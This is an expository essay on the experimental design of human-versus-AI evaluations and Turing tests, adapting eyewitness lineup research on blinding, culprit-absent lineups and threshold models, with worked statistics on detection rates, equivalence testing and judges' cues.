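Video is useful because a lineup that starts out double-blind can stop being so. Kovera and Evelo mention cases in which someone who knew which person was the suspect walked in before the eyewitness had finished. A recording lets others see what happened, though evidence is mixed on whether people can spot suggestive behaviour in such recordings.

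Some police forces can't find an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is. New Jersey's jury instructions, which Clark quotes, mention an alternative in which the officer can't see the photographs while the eyewitness looks at them. The officer still knows who the suspect is but can't tell which face the eyewitness is looking at, so can't time a hint to the suspect's photograph.

### Who can give the AI away

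Hints from an evaluator's staff can push the result toward the outcome they want. Suppose judges working alone would identify the AI 55% of the time. A moderator who wants them to succeed, and whose hints correct a fifth of their mistakes, would raise that to 64%. A developer who wants the AI to pass, and whose hints spoil a fifth of the right answers, would lower it to 44%. The same AI's win rate would be 36% in the first test and 56% in the second.

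*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report whether participants, administrators, graders and analysts were blind, and state when blinding was impossible. The table applies this recommendation to comparisons between people and AI. Its steps are mostly inferences from lineup research and ordinary experimental practice.

| Who | What they could do | Blinding step | Where blinding fails |
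|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who brief participants | Encourage one side more, or hint to judges what to look for | Give everyone a fixed written briefing before software assigns the AI's position | Whoever writes the AI's prompt knows about it, so this person should not meet the judges |
| Moderators | Allow extra time, fix one side's problems sooner, or react to a judge's remarks | Call the participants A and B, hide the conversations from the moderator, and keep a log of every message to judges | A moderator who has to read the conversation may recognise the AI |
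| Comparison humans | Try unusually hard, give up, or act a part | Use work that people finished before anyone planned the comparison | People can't compete to seem human without knowing about the contest |
| Judges and graders | Mark the source instead of the work | Remove names and file details, and shuffle the order | Style or quality may reveal the source |
| Analysts | Choose exclusions or methods that suit a hoped-for result | Replace "AI" and "human" with codes until every decision is final | A large or familiar difference may reveal the code |

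Online text tests can avoid most of the risk from briefers and moderators, because software can assign the participants, show the instructions and record the verdicts. Lindsay and Mah proposed running police lineups by computer in this way, and an AI evaluator can set up such a system far more easily than a small police force can. The risk is greater at public contests and in tests of speech or physical tasks, where staff and judges share a room.

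Software doesn't remove the problem of feedback. In tests with several rounds, like Jones and Bergen's, judges who find out after each round whether they were right may learn what gives the AI away, which would make the later rounds a different test. Praise could also distort the confidence ratings that an ROC curve needs. Judges should give their verdict, confidence and reasons before hearing any result, and preferably hear none until the last round is over.

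Comparison humans are the hardest people to blind. In a three-party Turing test, they have to know they are competing with a machine if their task is to prove they are human. If the claim being tested is about everyday conversation, the evaluator could invite them to chat with a stranger and tell them about the AI afterwards. This blinding would last only until a judge asked whether they were human. The evaluator would also have to tell the judge to chat normally, which would make it a different test.

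In performance comparisons, professionals who know they are being compared with an AI may work harder than usual, or may resent the exercise and put in less effort. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using work that people have already completed for clients, as the Remote Labor Index does. If people have to do new work, the evaluator can describe it only as a paid assignment and ask permission for the comparison later, though some will refuse.

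Analysts can bias a result even though they start work after the judges have finished. Suppose an AI wins 210 of 400 games, or 52.5%, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.32). An analyst who can see the results decides that the judges were careless in 40 games and removes them. If the AI lost 32 of those games, its win rate rises to 202 out of 360, or 56%, and the result becomes statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). The analyst may honestly believe that those judges were careless, after examining the AI's losses more closely than its wins.

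Under the guidelines, researchers should register such exclusions in advance, report how many people they removed and why, and give the results with and without them. Where the rules leave room for judgement, a colleague can also replace the labels "AI" and "human" with X and Y, and reveal which is which only after the analyst has fixed the exclusions and the method.

Some studies can't hide the AI from participants. In a trial that compares doctors working with and without an AI assistant, every doctor knows which group they are in. The guidelines suggest giving the group without AI the same screen with the AI features switched off, so that the benefits of a better layout aren't credited to the AI. Doctors with the assistant may still be more enthusiastic. The people who grade the doctors' decisions can be blinded, as long as nothing in the records mentions the assistant.

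### Measuring the effect of a label

Graders who distrust machines might give work lower marks if it is labeled "AI", while graders who expect machines to be accurate might give it higher marks. An evaluator can't learn the size of this effect from lineup research, because eyewitnesses don't grade work. The evaluator can measure it by labeling each piece of work "AI" for a randomly chosen half of the graders and "human" for the rest. Since the work is identical under both labels, a consistent difference in marks must come from the label.

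Suppose graders give the AI's work an average of 68 out of 100 when it is labeled "AI" and 74 when it is labeled "human". They give the humans' work 66 and 72 under the same labels. The "human" label therefore adds six points, and the AI's work scores two points higher than the humans' when both have the same label. The table shows what different tests would find.

| What graders see | AI's work | Humans' work | AI's lead |
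|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| Swapped labels | 74 | 66 | +8 |
| No labels, and graders guess right 50% of the time | 71 | 69 | +2 |
| No labels, but graders guess right 65% of the time | 70.1 | 69.9 | +0.2 |

With true labels, graders rate the better work lower. Removing the labels restores its lead only if graders can't guess where the work came from. When they guess right 65% of the time, almost all of the lead disappears. This last row assumes that a guess influences graders as strongly as a printed label, which probably overstates the effect, since people are less sure of a guess.

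Graders in such a study see false labels, so the evaluator must tell them afterwards that the labels were false. The main comparison should use different graders, who see no labels. A few dozen pieces may be enough to show whether the label matters for this kind of work, but a label that lowers scores by six points among illustrators might not lower them at all among accountants.

Hiding labels does little to blind graders who know AI writing well. GDPval's graders saw no labels, but some may have recognised an AI's habits anyway. Giving all the work the same formatting removes some clues, but the evaluator still needs to check whether any remain.

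### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest test of blinding is to ask graders which work they think came from the AI, how sure they are and why. The evaluator should ask after graders have handed in all their marks, because asking earlier would prompt them to look for signs of AI.

In a hypothetical test, graders compare 200 pairs of work, each with one piece by an AI and one by a person. They choose the better piece in each pair, then guess which one the AI made.

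| Guess about the source | Pairs | Pairs in which the grader preferred the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 130 | 52 (40%) |
| Wrong | 70 | 42 (60%) |
| All | 200 | 94 (47%) |

The graders guessed right 65% of the time (95% interval 58% to 72%), so they could partly tell the sources apart. The interval would be wider if each grader judged many pairs. The graders also preferred the piece they believed was human 60% of the time, whether or not they were right.

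That pattern has two possible explanations. Graders may favour work because they think a person made it, or they may first decide which piece is better and then assume a person made it. In the second case, the label would not affect their marks, but the table would look the same.

In medicine, too, researchers widely agree that they should check whether blinding worked but have not agreed on how, Applied Clinical Trials reported in 2015. Niacin, in doses large enough to affect blood fats, makes many patients flush and itch. This side effect lets them guess that they aren't taking a placebo, whether or not the drug helps them. But patients in a trial may also guess correctly because the treatment made them feel better. In an AI comparison, a habit of using headings is like the flush, while a correct answer to a problem that few people can solve is more like feeling better.

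A difference in quality alone can therefore make blinding look as though it failed. Suppose the AI's work is better in 70% of pairs, and graders can tell which piece is better but have no other clue to its source. Graders who believe that AI does better work will guess right 70% of the time, and those who believe that people do better work will guess right 30% of the time. A group split evenly between the two beliefs would average 50%, which looks like perfect blinding even though every grader has a firm idea of which piece is the AI's. An evaluator should check each grader's guesses and confidence before treating an average near 50% as evidence that blinding worked.

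Several comparisons can help separate style from quality. If the tasks have an answer key, the evaluator can look only at pairs in which both pieces earned the same score. If graders still guess right 65% of the time on those pairs, they are probably using something other than correctness. Uninformed judges who see only the layout can show whether format is enough to identify the AI. The graders' reasons may also help, although people do not always know what influenced them.

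The guidelines recommend measuring agreement among graders, and suggest a minimum of 0.70 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement does not prove that the graders are blinded, because their scores will also agree closely if they all recognise the AI's style and mark it down.

When the cause of the guesses is unclear, the evaluator can calculate the result under each explanation. In the example, if quality led to the guesses, the graders' 47% preference for the AI's work needs no correction. If the guesses led to the preferences, the best estimate is how often graders would prefer the AI's work if they guessed right half the time, which is the average of 40% and 60%, or 50%. The two results are only three points apart, so the imperfect blinding hardly matters to a claim that the AI and the professionals do about equally good work, though it would matter a great deal to a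 claim that the professionals are slightly better.

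## Panels with no AI in them, and what a result at chance shows

Even a fully blinded test can mislead if every panel contains an AI, because the evaluator never learns how often judges would pick someone as the AI even when no AI was present. Lineup researchers avoid this problem by showing some eyewitnesses the culprit among fillers and others a culprit-absent lineup, in which an innocent suspect takes the culprit's place. If they used only culprit-present lineups, a procedure that pushed every eyewitness to choose would look good, because it would produce more identifications of the culprit.

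### Relative judgement

A 1993 experiment by Gary Wells, described by Wells and colleagues, shows that an eyewitness who picks the culprit may not have recognised him. The researchers told 200 eyewitnesses to a staged crime that the culprit might not be in the lineup. When he was in it, 54% picked him and 21% picked nobody. For the other eyewitnesses, the researchers removed his photograph without replacing it. If the 54% had all truly recognised him, about 75% of this second group should have picked nobody, but only 32% did. Most of the others picked a filler instead, and one filler's share rose from 13% to 38%.

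Wells and colleagues call it relative judgement when an eyewitness chooses the lineup member who looks most like the culprit. Somebody always fits best, so this method can never lead an eyewitness to conclude that the culprit is missing. In an absolute judgement, the eyewitness compares each face with their memory of the culprit and picks one only if the match is good enough.

The experiment doesn't prove that eyewitnesses judge relatively. A witness with a low absolute standard might find that both the culprit and a filler meet it, then pick the culprit as the better match when he is present and the filler when he isn't. Either way, many witnesses who picked the culprit would have picked someone else if he had been absent.

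This is why police tell eyewitnesses that the culprit may not be there. In a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, 78% of eyewitnesses picked somebody from a culprit-absent lineup when they believed the culprit was in it and had no "none of these" option. When they were warned that he might be absent and given that option, 33% did. When the culprit was present, 87% of those who were warned still picked him.

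Showing the faces one at a time was also supposed to discourage relative judgement, because an eyewitness can't compare a face with those still to come. But *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* later found that showing faces this way mainly makes eyewitnesses demand more evidence before choosing, and has little or no effect on discriminability, which is how well they tell people apart. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) reports that in every study that found a significant difference, discriminability was better when all the faces were shown together.

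### What each kind of Turing test asks of the judge

A three-party Turing test requires a relative judgement, because a judge who finds both partners convincing, or neither, still has to choose one as the human.

Jones and Bergen see this as a strength, because the judge can compare the machine with a real person. But the result can't show whether the judge would have suspected an AI without being told one was there.

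In a two-party test, judges rely on their own standard for how human someone has to seem and their own guess about how many participants are machines, so the results are easy to misread. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used this format to test a prediction that judges would perform at chance with GPT-4. Jones and Bergen cite a two-party result in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That is chance performance only if the judges called real people human equally often. If they called 70% of real people human, they could tell the two apart to some extent, and the normal model used earlier would put GPT-4's win rate in a three-party test at only about 38%.

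### All-human panels

An evaluator could include some panels that contain only humans, as lineup researchers do with culprit-absent lineups. The evaluator would tell judges that each panel has one AI or none, and let them answer "none". Judges should not know how many panels of each kind there are.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out that Turing's original game used a version without a machine as the standard for comparison. An all-human panel applies the same idea to false accusations.

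Suppose judges see panels of six and say that somebody is an AI in 45% of the mixed panels and 40% of the all-human panels, where every accusation is wrong. The AI's presence has then raised accusations by only five percentage points, although the 45% figure alone might suggest that judges detect the AI almost half the time.

The detection rate is slightly higher than five points, because some judges who detected the AI would otherwise have accused somebody by guessing. If *d* is the share of judges who detect the AI, and the rest accuse somebody 40% of the time, then

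*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.40 = 0.45

which gives *d* = 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. Even that may be luck. With 200 judges for each kind of panel, the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from about −5 to 15 points. An evaluator would need roughly 1,500 judges for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

All-human panels can also help identify unreliable judges. Wells and colleagues describe an experiment in which some eyewitnesses first viewed a blank lineup without knowing it contained no suspect. Those who picked nobody from it were far less likely to later make a false identification from the real lineup. An evaluator could likewise begin with an all-human panel and report results separately for judges who accused somebody and those who did not.

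### The two-high threshold model

The evaluator also needs to know whom the judges accused, and why. Winter, Menne and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, introduced a way to estimate this for lineups. Their two-high threshold model treats an eyewitness's decision as a series of steps:

- If the culprit is present, the eyewitness detects him with probability *dP* and picks him.
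- If the culprit is absent, the eyewitness detects his absence with probability *dA* and picks nobody.
- If detection fails, the eyewitness picks the suspect with probability *b* because something makes the suspect stand out.
- If that doesn't happen either, the eyewitness guesses with probability *g*, and the guess lands on each of the *n* lineup members with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise, the eyewitness picks nobody.

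The "high thresholds" are the two kinds of detection, which the model assumes are never mistaken. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of every response.

| Response | Culprit present | Culprit absent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | *dP* + (1 − *dP*)(*b* + (1 − *b*)*g*/*n*) | (1 − *dA*)(*b* + (1 − *b*)*g*/*n*) |
| Picks a filler | (1 − *dP*)(1 − *b*)*g*(1 − 1/*n*) | (1 − *dA*)(1 − *b*)*g*(1 − 1/*n*) |
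| Picks nobody | (1 − *dP*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) | *dA* + (1 − *dA*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) |

The probabilities in each column add up to 1, so each kind of lineup supplies two independent figures, and the four together are exactly enough to estimate the four unknowns. An ROC curve uses less of this information. *Delays reduce culprit-presence detection but do not affect guessing-based selection* (2025) points out that the curve puts filler choices and refusals to choose in the same category, although in a culprit-absent lineup choosing a filler is a mistake and refusing to choose is correct.

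Winter and colleagues checked the model with four experiments of about 750 people each, using the video of football hooligans from the morphing experiments. Each experiment changed something that should affect one of the four probabilities. The table gives the results for lineups that showed all the faces at once.

| Probability | What the researchers changed | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| *dP* | The video lasted 130 seconds or 13 | 38% picked the culprit after the long video and 17% after the short one |
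| *b* | Every face except the suspect's had a large birthmark | Picks of an innocent suspect rose from 8% to 16% |
| *g* | Instructions said the culprit was likely or unlikely to be there | 56% or 37% picked somebody from culprit-absent lineups |
| *dA* | Every face in the culprit-absent lineups had a large birthmark | Correct refusals rose from 49% to 56% |

The intended probability changed significantly each time. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*, also found support for the model in eight sets of published data.

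The results for the 13-second video were much like those in the invented AI example. People picked somebody from 57% of the lineups that included the culprit and 53% of those that didn't. According to the model's equations, they detected the culprit about 6% of the time, compared with about 31% after the long video.

Eyewitnesses hardly ever detected that the culprit was absent. In the first three experiments, where the culprit-absent lineups had no giveaway, the estimated probability of detecting the absence (*dA*) was between 0.03 and 0.11. Most correct refusals therefore came from people who had noticed nothing and chose not to guess. A human or AI judge who answers "none" about an all-human panel may likewise have chosen not to guess, without detecting that the panel had no AI in it.

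Telling people that the culprit was unlikely to be there also lowered correct picks, from 38% to 32%. According to the model's equations, about half of this loss came from fewer lucky guesses. The rest came from a drop in detection that was not statistically significant. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* found that the same kind of instruction worked well with lineups of three, which also improved detection. With this combination, people identified the culprit more often than with ordinary lineups of six, and innocent suspects were at no greater risk. A small panel may suit an AI test for the same reason, since each judge has fewer conversations to follow.

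### Applying the model to an AI panel

In an AI panel, *dP* would be the chance that a judge recognises the AI, and *dA* the chance that a judge recognises that everyone is human. The guessing parameter, *g*, would be the chance that a judge accuses somebody without good evidence. The last parameter, *b*, would be the chance that a judge accuses somebody because of an irrelevant cue, such as a reply that always arrives after two seconds.

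To estimate *b*, the evaluator needs a counterpart to the innocent suspect. One human in each all-human panel could stand in for the AI, with the same two-second delay on every reply. If judges accuse the stand-in more often than the other humans, the delay is probably the reason.

Three quite different situations could produce the invented figures of 45% and 40%.

| Situation | Mixed panel: AI / a human / none | All-human panel: stand-in / another human / none |
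|---|---|---|
| Judges detect the AI 8% of the time | 14% / 31% / 55% | 7% / 33% / 60% |
| They detect it 8% of the time, and a cue draws 10% of those who detect nothing | 22% / 23% / 55% | 15% / 25% / 60% |
| They never detect the AI, but recognise 11% of all-human panels | 7.5% / 37.5% / 55% | 7% / 33% / 60% |

In the second situation, judges accuse the AI almost as often as the five humans combined. An evaluator who had only the mixed panels and assumed there were no irrelevant cues would estimate detection at 17.5%, about twice the true figure. In the third, the AI receives exactly one sixth of the accusations, as it would if judges were guessing, so the 8% estimate based on the totals alone would be wrong.

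The model assumes that *b* and *g* are the same in both kinds of panel, which may not hold for conversations. Police lineups keep *b* the same fairly naturally, because police prepare a lineup the same way whether or not their suspect is guilty. An evaluator has to arrange this with the stand-in. Guessing could also differ if the panel members talk to one another, because an odd reply from the AI might make the humans behave oddly too.

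A more serious problem is that judges can be confidently wrong. In the model, every false accusation that isn't due to *b* is a guess, and guesses fall on the AI at the chance rate. But a judge who believes that only machines write perfect sentences will accuse the most careful human writer every time. If that draws accusations away from the AI, the AI's share falls below 1/*n*, which the model can't represent because *b* can't be negative.

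Memory may also vary by degree rather than work in all-or-nothing steps. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, had people rank faces by how likely they were to have seen them before. If failing to recognise a face leaves a person with no information, a well-learned face that isn't ranked first should be ranked second no more often than a poorly learned face that isn't ranked first. Their results instead supported a continuous scale of memory strength, on which a person who misses the right face may still find it more familiar than most of the others. The main rival model uses such a scale. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* describes a culprit-absent lineup of six under that model as six random draws from the range of familiarity that innocent faces produce. How machine-like somebody seems to a judge is probably a matter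 of degree too.

Winter and colleagues reply that every model simplifies, and that what matters is whether the simplification is useful. They also acknowledge that their estimates describe groups rather than individuals, since each person viewed only four lineups. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) have since added confidence to the model in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*. Among their 1,565 participants, detection led to high confidence more often than guessing did, which is another reason to record judges' confidence.

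### Why a win rate near 50% is not enough

Most published tests have no all-human panels, and the claim that the AI is indistinguishable from people rests on a win rate near 50%. Kabbach observes that if a machine is indistinguishable from people, judges must misidentify it half the time. But judges can also be wrong half the time for other reasons, so a 50% error rate doesn't prove that the machine is indistinguishable.

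A result near chance may mean that the judges aren't paying attention. If attentive judges would mistake an AI for the human in only 20% of games, but four in five judges click at random, the AI's win rate will be 44%.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, to rule this out. Judges clicking at random would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time, but judges picked it in only 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the 15-minute ones. Even if attentive judges never mistook ELIZA for the human, at most about 46% of the verdicts in the shorter games could have been random. The true share was probably lower, because some judges chose ELIZA after finding it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

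Checking that judges can recognise ELIZA is useful, but it shows only that the test can detect a very large difference. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific workers, which was not significantly below 50%. If its true win rate had been 40%, a test with 76 games would have missed the difference about half the time, even if the same judges clearly recognised ELIZA.

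A more demanding check would use a system that is only slightly worse than the one under test. For example, the evaluator could secretly replace the AI with ELIZA in one game out of five. If the AI's true win rate is 50%, this mixture should win about 45%. A test that can't distinguish the mixture's win rate from 50% can't rule out a weakness of that size in the AI. Detecting this five-point difference reliably would take about 500 games.

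A win rate well above 50% also counts against indistinguishability. GPT-4.5's 73% with a persona is nearly as far from 50% as ELIZA's 23%, so judges must have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and people but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen accept that this could count as failing a strict test of indistinguishability, but reply that people also vary in how human they seem, so a machine can succeed by seeming more human than most of them.

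### The Finnish test

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish. They expected the AI to fail because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Judges asked a person and ChatGPT 5.2 the same questions, with no time limit. The AI had written its own instructions for passing as human, and the software prompted it to match the length of the human's answer.

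At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers measured this with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect)/(correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 means that the judges performed at chance. Here the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03. The researchers had preregistered that the AI would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, so it passed.

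The margin of error makes this a weak result. The judges' scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error is 0.97/√36, or 0.16. The 95% interval is

0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16

which runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody were undecided, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68% of the time, and −0.30 that they were right 35% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish an AI that fools everyone equally well from one that most judges can identify.

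The rule is also easier to pass with a small sample. With only nine judges and the same standard deviation, the AI would have passed even with a ratio of 0.7, which corresponds to judges being right 85% of the time.

### Equivalence testing

In an ordinary significance test, the evaluator assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this, which weak data rarely do. An equivalence test requires the evaluator to assume instead that there is a difference large enough to matter, and then to show that there isn't.

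The evaluator first decides how large a difference would matter. For example, they might treat an identification ratio between −0.10 and 0.10 as practically equal to chance, which means judges are right between 45% and 55% of the time if nobody is undecided. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a true ratio of −0.10 or lower and one to reject a true ratio of 0.10 or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

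The first row of the table is the Finnish result, and the others are invented results with the same standard deviation.

| Judges | Identification ratio | 90% interval | Significantly different from chance? | Equivalent to chance within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.30 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

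The Finnish test could establish equivalence only if the evaluator treated a ratio of just over 0.30, or judges being right 65% of the time, as practically equal to chance. In the last row, judges do better than chance at telling the AI from people, but the difference may be too small to matter. If an AI's true ratio is zero, a test needs about 800 judges for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.10. The evaluator has to set the limits before seeing the interval, because afterward they can always choose limits that contain it.

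### Cues that cancel out

Even with 800 Finnish judges, the study would not have shown that the AI wrote like a person. The judges also gave 178 verdicts, one after each question, and explained each one. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these verdicts by the kind of cue the judge had used.

| Cue | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tastes, memories and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
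| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and limits of AI | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The overall ratio was close to zero (−0.02) only because the gains and losses balanced. Personal cues and knowledge of AI produced about 17 more right answers than wrong ones, while language produced about 20 more wrong answers than right ones. These categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the verdicts.

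Judges made their worst mistakes with colloquial Finnish. In 23 verdicts, they took it as a sign of a human writer, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The AI was instructed to use everyday expressions, and it evidently did so more noticeably than many of the people. Judges would have done well to treat slang as a sign of a machine. A new group might learn to do this, and the same AI would fail.

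### Encoding, readout and awareness

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguished two possible reasons for such failures. In a failure of encoding, the texts contain no information about who wrote them, so no judge could succeed. In a failure of readout, the information is there but judges miss it or misuse it. Zhao and colleagues also measured "meta-readout", whether judges know which cues they used.

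The researchers collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. They kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the AI by its mistakes. Each of 3,824 human judges saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same question. Half the judges had to find the human's answer, and the other half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged answers from their own generation.

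The researchers measured encoding by training a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. The table compares these results with the judges' sensitivity, where zero is chance. The percentages in brackets are the approximate accuracy each sensitivity score implies for a judge with no preference for the first or second answer.

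| Judges and texts | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

People who had to find the human's answer did little better than chance against GPT-5. With 100 judges, an accuracy of 55% would not differ significantly from guessing, and an evaluator might have declared GPT-5 indistinguishable from people. The classifier and the GPT-5 judges show that the answers contained information that could tell them apart, so the near-chance result came mostly from people's failure to use it.

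The wording of the question also mattered. People did significantly better against GPT-5 when they had to find the AI than when they had to find the human, although with only two answers to choose from, the tasks were logically the same. Jones and Bergen's judges had to pick the human, which was the harder task against GPT-5.

Judges may have had trouble telling the AI from people partly because they relied on outdated clues. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not. Judges still gave length substantial weight and made little use of the clues that now distinguished the AI, which were its heavier punctuation and fewer typing errors. Frequent chatbot users avoided this mistake when asked to identify the AI.

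The classifier had an advantage over the human judges because it learned from labelled examples, while each person made a single judgement without practice. Some of its cues, such as typing errors, would be irrelevant in a test of reasoning. The AI was answering questions about stories and had not been told to pass as human. An AI with a persona might leave fewer or different cues.

A poor classifier score would not prove a failure of encoding either, since a judge might notice a feature outside the chosen 12.

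The GPT-5 judges were much better at finding the AI than at explaining how. They usually named cues that had influenced their choices, but sometimes got the direction wrong. For example, they reported treating an analytical tone and greater detail as signs of AI, but their choices show that they treated both as signs of a human. Human judges' explanations matched their choices better. An evaluator who uses an AI judge to learn which cues identify a system as AI should therefore infer them from the judge's choices and not rely on its explanations.
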